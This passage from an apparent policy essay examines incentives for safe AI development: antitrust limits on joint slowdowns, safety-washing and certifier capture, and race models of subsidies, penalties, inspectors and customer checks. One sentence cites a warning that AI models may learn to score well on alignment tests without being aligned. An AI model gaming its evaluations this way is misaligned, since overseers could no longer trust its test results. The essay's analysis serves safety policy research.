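Computing power is harder to offer as an advantage open to all developers. A government could reserve time on public supercomputers for developers with good safety practice, and a cloud company could offer them lower prices or earlier access to new chips. When chips are scarce, however, giving one developer priority delays others. A cloud company may also own shares in the developer it favours, which makes its judgement of safety less credible.

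A reward of free chips could help the recipient build more powerful models faster. Restricting the chips to safety tests would only partly prevent this, because the developer could then move its own chips from testing to training. Race models could be used to study how rivals would react to the recipient's faster progress.

### Permission to coordinate

Companies could also agree to slow down together. Lawfare reported that Anthropic has said it expects it would slow or temporarily pause development if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Such an agreement raises problems under antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors.

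Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute on agreements between companies, prohibits those that restrain trade. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) explains that courts usually apply one of two tests. They treat price fixing and dividing up markets as illegal in themselves, whatever the companies' reasons. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. A company that slows down on its own has made no agreement, so Section 1 doesn't stop it.

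Sharing test methods or accident reports is easier to defend under antitrust law than a joint pause, which could look like a restriction on output, a classic violation of the Sherman Act. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic jointly evaluated the safety of their models, but only those already available to the public. Felstead suggests that they may have left out unreleased models for fear of regulators.

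A good safety reason may not make such an agreement legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that competitive bidding for engineering work would endanger the public. One expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) says the decision arguably prevents regulators from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition.

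Existing law gives cooperating companies some protection from antitrust claims. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees the rule of reason for qualifying joint research and limits damages to the actual loss instead of triple that amount, but it excludes agreements to restrict output. A 2015 law allows companies to share information about cyber threats. Companies can also ask the Justice Department for its view of a specific plan, which it gives in a business review letter. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the public debate suggests.

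Felstead would go further and let companies restrict output for a limited time when they find a specific danger, subject to review. A Senate bill introduced in July 2026, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, includes part of this idea. According to Senator Schiff's office, it would give developers a legal defence when they work together in good faith solely on certain AI security risks. PolicyRisk says that the bill would cover limited joint delays, with written notice to the Justice Department, and that courts could stop conduct that harmed competition. Because the bill focuses on defined security risks, it is poorly suited to a general slowdown.

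On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for AI companies to slow down together. He asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Associated Press, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed the idea of federal safety rules but said the companies didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin.

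Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, asking to represent subscribers across the country. Their complaint relies heavily on the public replies that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind made on the day of the essay, agreeing with it. The plaintiffs argue that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). The case will probably depend largely on whether the replies amounted to an agreement or only expressed similar opinions.

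The government's response was unfriendly. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. Godoy (2026) reports in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. By October, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the Trump administration was calling the companies' request "moat-digging", a term for leading companies protecting themselves from new competitors.

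In November the Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published the views of a panel of antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from regulators would help. One warned that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that restrict competition. Another feared that new technology would soon make Congress's rules obsolete, whereas regulators can amend or withdraw guidance more easily. At least one would accept an exemption for explicit coordination.

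Guidance would probably be enough for shared tests and accident reports. It is less likely to be enough for a joint pause, because private plaintiffs can still sue and courts don't have to accept the regulators' view. Legal permission also would not stop a company from breaking the pause. In the two-company game, each company still gains 2 by going fast after the other has promised to be careful. The agreement would need a penalty larger than that gain and inspectors who could detect a breach.

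### The problem of measuring safety

Most of these rewards depend on a proxy for safety, such as money spent, a certificate or a test result, and companies will aim at whatever earns the reward. A tax credit is especially easy to exploit because much safety work also improves the product, as the training that made InstructGPT follow instructions did. A developer could therefore claim a good deal of ordinary product development as safety work.

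Arbel acknowledges the danger of "safety-washing", in which a company presents other work as safety work. He replies that the US tax authority already judges claims for research credits, and that it could demand detailed records and use the industry's emerging benchmarks. This is a reasonable way to deal with false claims, but it doesn't address genuine research that is useless. An official can establish that a company ran a test without knowing whether the test would detect a dangerous model. Benchmarks are a doubtful solution because, as Cotra warns, models may simply learn to score well on alignment tests.

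Larger rewards can backfire. They make being careful more attractive, but they also give companies reason to spend more on fooling the checker. Certifiers competing for clients may also be lenient, as the Judiciary Committee warned, and the original SB 813 let each certifier audit its own independence. McNerney's April 2025 amendments added rules on conflicts of interest and disclosure of certification income.

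The people who write the standard may also benefit from it. Fathom, the organisation that sponsored SB 813, hoped to become a certifier and told the committee that only a handful of organisations probably had the necessary expertise. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes a later version of the bill, which would have created a seven-member commission to write standards, with two seats for businesses that develop or use AI. An established company in one of those seats could favour the tests it already runs. It could also favour paperwork that a large company can easily afford and a new one can't, which would nearly reserve the market advantage for large companies.

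Leaving the industry out also has drawbacks, since many of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. The June 2026 version included academics, workers' representatives and civil society on the commission to limit the industry's influence. It also let independent experts propose standards and required a review every year. Size thresholds are another way to protect newcomers. SB 315, which the Illinois legislature passed in 2026, requires annual independent audits only of large developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

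Recapture and liability avoid part of the problem because they respond to actual harm, which is harder for a company to hide than a test score is to improve. They work best when accidents are common enough to reveal which companies are careless, since the penalty for a rare catastrophe comes too late.

Measurement errors also do more damage under some designs than others. A tax credit for worthless research wastes public money, but a mistaken certificate that gives immunity from lawsuits leaves injured people to bear their own losses and gives the developer less reason to find the fault. Trade groups opposing AB 1405 had an interest in resisting audits when they described AI auditing as "virtually non-existent", but the field does lack settled methods. Until measurement improves, small rewards for actions an inspector can confirm are safer than broad legal protection.

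## What race models predict when one developer is favoured

In the two-company game, a bonus reserved for A did not change B's choice. In that game, each company could only be careful or fast, and there was no prize for arriving first. In race models, companies choose how much safety to give up, and helping one makes it harder for the other to win.

### Teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the model on which much of this work builds. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI works without causing a disaster. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. Each team's "enmity" is how much it minds losing. At an enmity of 0, a team does not care who builds the AI, and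 at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. For example, if enmity is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.2 but chooses a safety level of 0.5, the second team can win by choosing a level just under 0.3. That gives the second team nearly a 30% chance of success instead of none. The leader therefore has to keep lowering its safety until it reaches 0.2, where the second team could overtake only by taking no precautions.

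Under this rule, a subsidy to the team that is behind reduces the danger only if it is more than twice the gap between the teams. Suppose A has a capability of 0.5 and B has 0.7, so B wins with a safety level of 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. Adding 0.1 to A's capability halves the gap and raises the chance of disaster to 90%. Adding 0.2 makes the teams level, and disaster becomes certain. The danger falls below 80% only when the subsidy exceeds 0.4, because A then leads by more than B did. If A had been ahead from the start, any subsidy to A would have reduced the danger. But the teams differ only in capability, so the model cannot show whether favouring the more careful team makes a difference.

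### A model of cheaper computing power

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, take up that question. In their model a developer buys computing power at a price *r* and divides it between performance (*x* units) and safety (*y* units). Four formulas describe the race:

- Performance: *p* = *B* · *x*ᵝ
- Odds against causing a disaster: *s* = *A* · *y*ᵅ / *p*ᶿ
- Chance of winning: *q* = the developer's own *p*, divided by the total for all developers
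- Expected payoff: σ*q* − (1 − σ)*d* − *r*(*x* + *y*)

*A* and *B* measure how productive computing power is in each use, and α and β measure how quickly each output grows as a developer spends more. Odds of *s* = 9 mean a 90% chance of avoiding disaster. The exponent θ represents the safety tax. When it is high, a more powerful system is much harder to make safe, and when it is zero, performance has no effect on safety.

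In the payoff, σ is the probability that nobody causes a disaster. The winner gets a prize worth 1 if there is no disaster. If there is one, the prize is lost and every developer loses *d*. In the main version of the model, any developer can cause a disaster, including the losers, so σ is the product of each developer's chance of avoiding one. In the other version, only the winner can cause one.

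Whether making computing power cheaper for everyone improves safety depends on the safety tax. If two identical developers both double their spending on performance and on safety, the odds *s* change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). Safety improves if α is larger than θβ and deteriorates if it is smaller. In the paper's example, α and β are both one half, so the threshold is θ = 1. Above it, each developer's performance outgrows its ability to keep the system safe, and more expensive chips would make the race safer.

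Jensen and colleagues find that making computing power slightly cheaper for only one developer reduces overall safety, unless θ is low. But as that developer's price approaches zero, the probability of avoiding disaster approaches 1. The other developer can no longer compete, so the favoured one can spend its cheap computing power on safety instead of performance. This result depends on the prize having a fixed size. If a developer also values more powerful AI for its own sake, or wants it sooner, it has a reason to keep improving performance after its rivals have fallen behind.

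### A small and a large subsidy, worked through

The paper presents these results as curves, so an invented example may make the mechanism clearer. Let α, β, θ and *B* all equal 1, and let *A* equal 20. Either developer can cause a disaster, and the odds against its doing so are 20 times its safety spending divided by its performance spending. The careful developer thinks it would lose as much in a disaster as the prize is worth (*d* = 1), while its rival thinks it would lose a twentieth of the prize's value (*d* = 0.05).

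Each developer moves computing power between its two uses until the last unit is worth the same in both. With these values, its odds *s* must satisfy

*s* · [(1 + *s*) · *q*(1 − *q*) / (*q* + *d*) − 1] = 20.

The price has dropped out, which means that a subsidy affects a developer's safety only by changing its chance of winning. The sum *q* + *d* is what the developer stands to lose in a disaster, and *q*(1 − *q*) is how much its chance of winning responds to extra performance. Solving for both developers together gives these results when the rival pays full price:

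| Price the careful developer pays | Its chance of winning | Its computing power spent on safety | Rival's computing power spent on safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full price | 45% | 40% | 28% | 17.6% |
| Half price | 60% | 43% | 25% | 18.7% |
| A tenth | 85% | 56% | 23% | 17.8% |
| A twentieth | 91% | 63% | 24% | 16.4% |

At half price, the careful developer becomes slightly safer, but its rival becomes more dangerous by a larger amount, because its chance of winning has fallen from 55% to 40% and it has less to lose from a disaster. The subsidy helps only at a discount of about 91% or more, and even then the improvement comes from the careful developer's spending. The rival never returns to its original 28%. At discounts slightly deeper than the last row, the rival would do better to abandon the race. Jensen and colleagues say their model probably describes that situation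 poorly.

The changes are small, and the 91% threshold applies only to this example. With other values the threshold could be lower, or there might be no harmful range at all. The reason for the harm does carry over to other cases. A developer with little chance of winning also has little reason to protect the prize.

### Who counts as safety-conscious

In the same example, giving the half-price deal to the careless rival instead reduces the chance of disaster to 15.4%. The rival now has more to lose, so it raises its safety spending to 33%. The careful developer fears a disaster whoever wins, so it does not skimp on safety to catch up. Jensen and colleagues report the same pattern for many parameter values when "safety-conscious" means expecting a disaster to do serious harm.

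Race models reach a different answer when being safety-oriented means believing that safety is hard to achieve. A developer that thinks safety is hard will spend more to reach a given level of it than one that thinks it is easy. If the two beliefs are far enough apart and only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising the pessimist is always better than subsidising the optimist. If the beliefs are fairly close, the same subsidy may do more good if it goes to the optimist. The result does not hold when losers can also cause disasters.

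That last assumption can also reverse the advice in the worked example. If only the winner can cause a disaster, the chance of one starts at 10.6%. Half-price computing power for the careful developer reduces it to 9.7%, while the same discount for the rival reduces it only to 10.0%. The rival still becomes more reckless when the careful developer gets help, but its recklessness now matters only if it wins. So a government choosing whom to favour would need to know whether a company that is behind could still cause a catastrophe, for example by losing control of a model it uses internally.

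It would also need to know what the company believes, and public statements are a poor guide. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* considers three actors that each speed up because they believe they are better at safety than the others. A company with that belief may sound safety-oriented, but if its confidence comes from thinking safety is easy, it is the optimist in Jensen and colleagues' model. A developer that valued safety for its own sake, and not just to protect the prize, would be a better candidate for a subsidy, but the model does not include such a developer.

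When one developer is more skilled and gets twice as much performance from the same computing power, which one it is better to subsidise depends on the safety tax (θ). If the tax is low and anyone can cause a disaster, it is better to subsidise the weaker developer, because helping the stronger one widens the gap and pushes the weaker one to cut corners on safety. If the tax is higher, it is better to subsidise the stronger developer, because a close race would put both under pressure. If the tax is very high, a half-price subsidy to either one does harm.

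All these results come from a computer search in which each developer repeatedly adjusts to the other until neither gains by changing. Jensen and colleagues tested their claims at many parameter values but did not prove them. They suggest avoiding part of the problem by giving the discount only in return for a commitment to a certain level of safety.

### How many companies are in the race

A large enough subsidy would push out rivals, and in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, fewer teams usually means less danger. When enmity is 1, capabilities range from 0 to 1 and nobody knows anyone's capability, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. But more teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams then take risks, and a larger field makes a weak winner less likely.

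*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work. Each company divides scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more companies, more goes to speed, and the resulting AGI is more likely to be disastrous.

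The model also has a critical number of companies. Below it, a company can expect to gain from achieving AGI, but above it the expected value is negative and the companies race anyway. Wioletta Dziuda explains in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school, that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

The effect of extra resources on safety changes at the same point. Giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can make the outcome safer when there are few companies and more dangerous when there are many. Dziuda therefore favours limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. This differs from subsidising one careful company among many, and it has the usual drawbacks of reduced competition, such as higher prices.

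According to UChicago Harris, the model also implies that if one company can convincingly commit to spending more on safety and moving slowly, its competitors should slow down too. A government project that put safety before speed could have the same effect.

### When two companies slow down by themselves

Companies in these models choose once, or as if they had chosen once. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), two companies can instead change speed at any moment and respond to each other. Each can move at any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (the maximum), while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger as long as the more capable company stays at or below the level that safety knowledge can handle. Once it goes above that level, both companies face a risk of disaster, which would permanently end their profits.

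"Pacing" means advancing together at the speed of safety knowledge. Whether companies will do this depends on two comparisons. Let *a* be the rate at which a company's profit grows with its own capability, and *b* the rate at which it shrinks with its rival's. If both companies race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*). When the rate of disaster is below this amount, each company expects more profit if both race than if both pace, so neither will hold back for ever.

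A company whose rival will race whatever happens gives up (1 − *g*)*a* in profit growth by slowing down. This is more than in the previous case because the rival keeps gaining on it. The company will slow down only if the rate of disaster exceeds this higher figure, and in that case the race cannot be permanent.

With *a* = 2, *b* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1. Between them, both racing and pacing can be stable, and the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, the disaster rate is equivalent to 0.9 and one company has a small lead. If the rival will never slow down, the leader gets 0.3396 from slowing down temporarily and 0.3448 from racing at once. If the rival would slow down after catching up, the leader would do better to wait for it. Waiting gives up the lead in both cases, so a reserved advantage that puts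 a careful company ahead does not produce pacing unless that company expects its rival to slow down when the two are level.

Faster safety research lowers both thresholds, which makes pacing easier to sustain. Patience also helps, at least when the danger grows as companies move further ahead of safety knowledge. The model leaves out harm to the public, so companies that cared about such harm would be more willing to slow down than these results suggest.

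### Why hidden progress undermines restraint

Pacing in the middle range depends on the threat that if one company breaks away, the other will race too, and the first will lose the benefits of restraint. This threat is weaker when a company can develop a model in secret and reveal it only on release, because by the time the rival notices, the company has a lead it can keep.

In a simplified case with the same values of *a*, *b* and *g*, a constant disaster rate of 0.9 above the safe level and a discount rate of 3, whether the companies keep pacing depends on how quickly each would notice the other breaking away. Pacing for ever is worth 0.400 to each company. Breaking away is worth 0.345 if the rival notices immediately, but this approaches 0.417 as the delay in noticing grows. Both companies will therefore hold back only up to a certain delay. Below the lower threshold, pacing is never stable,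 because a company prefers to race even when its rival can see everything. Above the upper threshold, pacing is stable whatever the delay.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator such as METR could shorten the delay by tracking unreleased models. Independent staff would then affect companies' incentives even if customers and regulators didn't read safety reports. But the evaluator would have to report a company's *capabilities*, and the report would have to reach its competitor quickly. If the company can redact commercially sensitive information, it could well remove what the competitor needs to know. Both companies would also need an evaluator, since one inside only A would inform B about A but leave B free to break away in secret.

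### Dividing the pressure to race

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) asks where the pressure to race comes from. His model covers the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each choose what share of their computing power to devote to making models more capable. Going slower gives safety research more time to accumulate before the most dangerous stage.

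He measures the pressure by the reduction in danger that a company demands before it will accept another month of delay. A common rule binding all three companies, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, would accept a month in return for a reduction of 0.25% in cumulative hazard, the model's running total of danger. That figure is simply the cost of receiving the profits a month later. A racing company demands 8.3%, which Gan divides into three parts:

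- 0.25% for the later profits
- 0.5% because each company counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates, so it needs a reduction three times as large to justify the same delay
- 7.5% for the contest, meaning the chance of winning a commercial prize that a rival would otherwise get

He then removes the causes one at a time. The table gives the results for his main case:

| | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
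|---|---|---|---|
| **Three companies racing** | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| **Each counts all the danger from its own research** | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| **Speed does not affect who wins the prize** | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| **Common rule** | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule if it is done first, but only the last 39% if companies already count all the danger from their own research. The average of the two is 65%. The order matters because a company that ignores two-thirds of the danger responds three times as strongly to any reward for speed.

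These figures are less informative than they look because they depend on Gan's assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability, and he sets the strength of the contest to produce that result. The contest therefore accounts for whatever the other two causes leave unexplained. When he starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe, the contest's average share falls to 44% and ignored danger becomes the larger cause, so it is safer to conclude that both matter.

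His results for a single careful company are discouraging. If only one of the three adopts the common rule's pace, the others cut their capability spending from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction that would follow if the rule bound all three. Rivals could even speed up in response to a small slowdown if the prize is small compared with what each company keeps win or lose.

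Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 on safety controls and audits. He concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each company can still choose its own speed and gains as much as before from going faster. Audits might make companies spend more on safety. But if every company raised its safety spending from 5% to 25% of computing power, racing companies would raise their capability spending from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 54%, compared with 4% under a common rule with the same safety spending.

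A fall from 75% to 54% would still be a large benefit, so the result supports adding a speed limit to the audits rather than dropping them. The model does not measure how well the audits would work.

### Where the models disagree

Gan argues that a voluntary pledge to go slowly would collapse, while Fudenberg and Koh find that companies can keep one without government help. The difference comes mainly from timing. Gan's companies choose a fixed level of research for the whole period, so none can punish a rival that breaks its word. Fudenberg and Koh let companies respond to each other, but they study only two companies and assume that each eventually sees what the other has done. In their model, the level of danger also determines whether companies race, whereas Gan's main case assumes that they do. Frontier developers do respond to one another's releases, which favours Fudenberg and Koh's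 approach, but there are more than two of them and much of their progress is hidden.

The models also conflict over transparency. Armstrong and colleagues find that a race is more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% when nobody knows any team's capability to 67% when everyone knows them all. A team that discovers a close competitor cuts its precautions, and the race ends before anyone can respond. Transparency helps in Fudenberg and Koh's model because the companies interact repeatedly, and each can make its restraint depend on the other's.

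Safety warnings can reveal progress too. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models an AI company that finds evidence of a dangerous capability and can warn the people who would have to defend against it. A competitor can take the warning as a sign that the company is ahead and may bring forward its next investment. Advanced companies lose more from this, so they withhold warnings more often. A subsidy for reporting produces more warnings, but it also makes each one more likely to speed up the competitor. Adding a confidential channel to a narrower audience can reduce the competitor's response.

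Gan favours the most openness. If every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would slow to the pace set by the common rule. This requires complete and instant publication, because a delay restores part of the head start. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who could use the findings too.

An evaluator's report could therefore restrain a competitor or provoke it, depending on what the report reveals and whether the competitor has already agreed to hold back. Details of a vulnerability are most useful to defenders and can be shared confidentially. A competitor needs a measure of overall capability to check that a promise is being kept, but without such a promise, it mainly learns from that measure how far behind it is.

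## What models of rewards, penalties and customer demand predict

In the race models, helping one developer can make its rivals more reckless. An incentive open to every developer avoids that problem, but someone has to supply it. The supplier might be other developers, inspectors paid by a government, or customers, all of whom have their own interests.

### Rewards and penalties between developers

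*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) uses evolutionary game theory, in which companies copy competitors instead of working out the best strategy, and are more likely to copy those that earn more. Developers from a population of 100 meet in pairs and race through many rounds towards a large prize. A safe developer pays for precautions and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe one pays nothing and moves at a higher speed, *s*. If the unsafe developer wins, it may suffer a disaster and lose everything.

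When the prize is much larger than the income earned along the way, two thresholds matter:

- Developers as a group earn more from being safe if the risk of disaster is above 1 − 1/*s*.
- Safe behaviour tends to spread by itself only if the risk is above 1 − 1/(3*s*).

If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, developers would earn more if they were all careful, but carelessness spreads because an unsafe developer always beats a safe one to the prize. Copying the opponent's last move does not help, since a developer that starts safe falls behind in the first round and never catches up. The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model could restrain each other because their race had no finish line and a disaster would ruin both.

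Han and colleagues then add two types of developer that act safely and try to influence others. Punishers slow down a competitor that has just acted unsafely, for example by reporting it or refusing to work with it. Rewarders speed up a safe competitor by sharing knowledge or staff. Both give up some of their own speed to do this.

Between the thresholds, punishment usually reduces unsafe behaviour at least as well as reward does. It can work even when it slows the punisher as much as the target. A reward must speed up the recipient more than it slows the giver, and it works better than punishment only when it is large and the recipient gains far more speed than the giver loses. If a reward slows the giver by 1.5 units and speeds up the recipient by 3, rewarders tend to displace unsafe developers at any risk above 44%, rather than above 78%. But safe developers that accept help and give none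 do even better and displace them, so rewarders remain rare. They still help safe behaviour recover after unsafe developers have taken over.

When the risk is below the lower threshold, all developers would earn more by racing, but strong penalties stop them. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. They therefore prefer rewards when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and penalties when the danger is clearly high. They base this advice only on the developers' own earnings. If a disaster would also hurt the public, some of that over-regulation would be worthwhile.

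The rewards also speed up development. In the example above, two developers that reward each other both move at a speed of 2.5, compared with 1.5 for an unsafe developer. This counts as a benefit in the model because danger comes only from skipping precautions. In the models of Gan and of Fudenberg and Koh, safety research needs time to keep up with development, so a reward of chips or staff could be harmful even if every recipient followed the rules.

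*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) proposes punishing only developers that sign a safety agreement and then break it. In its model of a short race, this leads to good outcomes at every level of risk considered. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) see such agreements as useful but not as a replacement for government targets, because the companies that sign them do not account for harm to outsiders.

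### How to pay inspectors

*Both Eyes Open* adds private regulators to the same race. The government requires every developer to use one, and each regulator decides whether to invest in good staff and tools. In the main example, a good regulator catches an unsafe developer 60% of the time and a poor one never does, but the good one costs 1 unit more to run. Developers can see whether their regulator is good, and some act safely only if it is.

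The table shows what regulators earn from such developers when the government offers 1.2 units:

| Payment rule | Good regulator | Poor regulator |
|---|---|---|
| **Flat fee** | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| **Bounty for catching unsafe developers** | −1 | 0 |
| **Fee, withdrawn if the regulator misses an unsafe developer** | 0.2 | 0 |

A flat fee does not change regulators' effort, because a regulator that does poor work gets the same fee and keeps the money it saves. A bounty for catching unsafe developers also fails, because developers act safely under a good regulator, which then catches nobody and has no income to cover its costs. A larger bounty could lead regulators to invest while developers were unsafe under any regulator, but the income would stop once developers learned to act safely. In the simulations, regulators end up doing poor work and developers end up unsafe.

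Withdrawing the fee after a missed violation works better because a good regulator is then paid for deterring unsafe behaviour as well as for catching it. The fee only has to exceed the extra cost of being a good regulator. Many regulators then pay that cost, but not all do, because if developers become safe out of habit, a regulator can cut its costs without missing any violations, and unsafe behaviour can then return.

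Bova and colleagues warn that a rating system that favours regulators for reporting violations would have the same effect as a cash bounty, and that bounties encourage regulators to exaggerate. An evaluator whose donors want dramatic findings has a similar incentive. Their preferred rule is also demanding, however, because the government must monitor developers well enough to discover what the regulator missed, and with a rare catastrophe it might find out too late.

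They also consider a government inspector that catches unsafe developers as often as private regulators do and never cuts its effort. They favour private regulators when the risk is uncertain because the inspector deters all unsafe behaviour between the thresholds but also slows developers when the risk is low. The advantage of private regulators shrinks if the harm to outsiders is large, because over-regulation then matters much less.

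Customers can also put pressure on regulators. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models regulators who receive funding only when people use AI. If customers cannot tell good regulators from bad ones, a regulator always saves money by not enforcing the rules, however severe the penalties for developers. Rewarding regulators for catching unsafe developers can produce a cycle in which enforcement makes developers safe, regulators stop enforcing, and unsafe developers return. If customers instead avoid AI overseen by a regulator with a bad reputation, good regulation can last. In the model's units, this works when enforcement costs the regulator 0.5 and AI use brings it 4, but not when enforcement costs 5.

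### Customers who check for themselves

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models customers who check products themselves, with regulators in the background. A customer uses a product repeatedly, and trusting the developer means checking less often. In one example, a developer earns 4 per round from each customer, safety costs it 0.5, and the penalty for being unsafe is 0.1. If the customer never checks, a safe developer earns 3.5 per round and an unsafe one earns 3.9. If the customer checks and leaves after the first of ten rounds because the product was unsafe, the unsafe developer averages 0.39 per round over the ten.

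With these payoffs, being safe is more profitable as long as more than about 11% of customers check and the rest always buy, so a minority who check can protect everyone. But checking costs money, and each customer would prefer to leave it to others. In the simulation, developers become safe and stay safe when checking is cheap. At a cost of 0.5 per check, they alternate between safe and unsafe behaviour. At a cost of 1, most customers stop checking, developers take advantage of this, and customers then give up the product. Public audits and standard documents could help by making checks cheaper. Bashir and colleagues conclude that penalties should also exceed the cost of safety.

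### Firms that pay for a safer model

Business customers have a direct reason to pay for safety when errors cost them money. In Tsoy's model, firms such as travel agencies can collect data for safety training themselves or pay their chatbots' provider more for a safer model. With a subscription fee that does not depend on use, the provider invests in extra safety if

*m* · φ · ρ · min(β*H*, λ) > λₚ.

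Here *m* is the number of client firms, and φ is the share of their gains that the provider can collect through its fee. *H* is each firm's loss from accidents without extra safety work, and β is how quickly that loss falls as safety data increases. A unit of data costs a firm λ and the provider λₚ. The provider's data is less specific to each firm's work, and ρ measures how well it carries over. The provider is more likely to invest when it has many clients, accidents are expensive and it can charge for the benefit.

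Suppose twelve travel agencies would each lose $100,000 a year to chatbot errors. Losses are inversely proportional to the amount of safety data, and a unit of data costs $1,000 for either an agency or the provider. Each agency wants ten units in total, which reduces its losses to $10,000. The provider's data is worth only the square root of its quantity (ρ = ½), and the provider gets half of what it saves its clients (φ = ½). The left side of the condition is $3,000 and the right side is $1,000, so the provider invests. Its best choice is nine units, including one in the basic model. These are worth three units to each agency, which adds the other seven itself.

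The next table shows how subsidies and fines change this invented example. Contributions are in units of an agency's own data, and the last column compares accidents with those of a chatbot that has had no extra safety work.

| Measure | Provider's contribution | Agency's contribution | Accidents remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 3 | 7 | 10% |
| **Subsidy for half the provider's data costs** | 6 | 4 | 10% |
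| **Subsidy for half the agencies' data costs** | 1.5 | 12.6 | 7.1% |
| **Fines that double an agency's loss per accident** | 3 | 11.1 | 7.1% |

The subsidy to the provider saves the agencies money but does not make the chatbots safer, because the agencies cut their own spending to match. It would improve safety only if the provider did so much safety work that the agencies added none of their own, which in this example would take more than twenty agencies with the same losses. A tax credit for frontier developers could therefore pay for work that their customers would otherwise have done. The fines reduce accidents as much as the subsidy to the agencies does and need no public money, but they lower profits and may discourage firms from using AI.

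Competition between the agencies encourages spending on safety, because safer chatbots help each agency take business from the others, but it also lowers the profits that safety protects. Adding client firms can therefore reduce safety when there are few of them and increase it when there are many, because the provider can then sell the same safety work to more clients. In Tsoy's extension to several providers, competition between them lowers fees but doesn't change safety spending, provided that switching is difficult enough for providers to make a profit.

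In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) find that a weak minimum standard that applies only to the firms using an AI model can make the final product less safe, because the provider cuts its own safety work and leaves the firms to make up the difference. Suitable standards for both the provider and the firms can avoid this and sometimes benefit both. In Tsoy's model, the provider doesn't cut back in this way. Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler costs and lack of competition between firms. Since the result depends on these details, it would be safer to regulate the provider as well.

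### Safety for buyers and safety for everyone else

In Tsoy's model, if accidents cost the client firms nothing, *H* is zero and neither the firms nor the provider spends anything extra on preventing accidents. Suppose each agency's chatbot also helps criminals write scam messages, which costs strangers $100,000 a year, and preventing this requires separate safety data. If the agencies pay none of that cost, the harm stays at $100,000, although ten units of data would reduce it to $10,000. If courts make each agency pay a quarter of the damage, it will want five units, and the harm will fall to $20,000.

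In Tsoy's model, moving existing liability from the agencies to the provider would not increase safety spending, because the provider would pass the cost on in its fees. Safety spending depends on how much of the harm the agencies and the provider must pay for in total. Extra liability increases safety spending when more training can prevent the accidents. Otherwise, it mainly reduces profits, which can also reduce safety spending.

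The customers in Bashir and colleagues' model have the same limitation. They leave an unsafe developer because its product harms them. If the product still benefits them, and the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety, the stable outcome is an unsafe product that everyone uses. Better information would not change this if all the harm fell on other people, because a customer would pay to check and gain nothing from the result.

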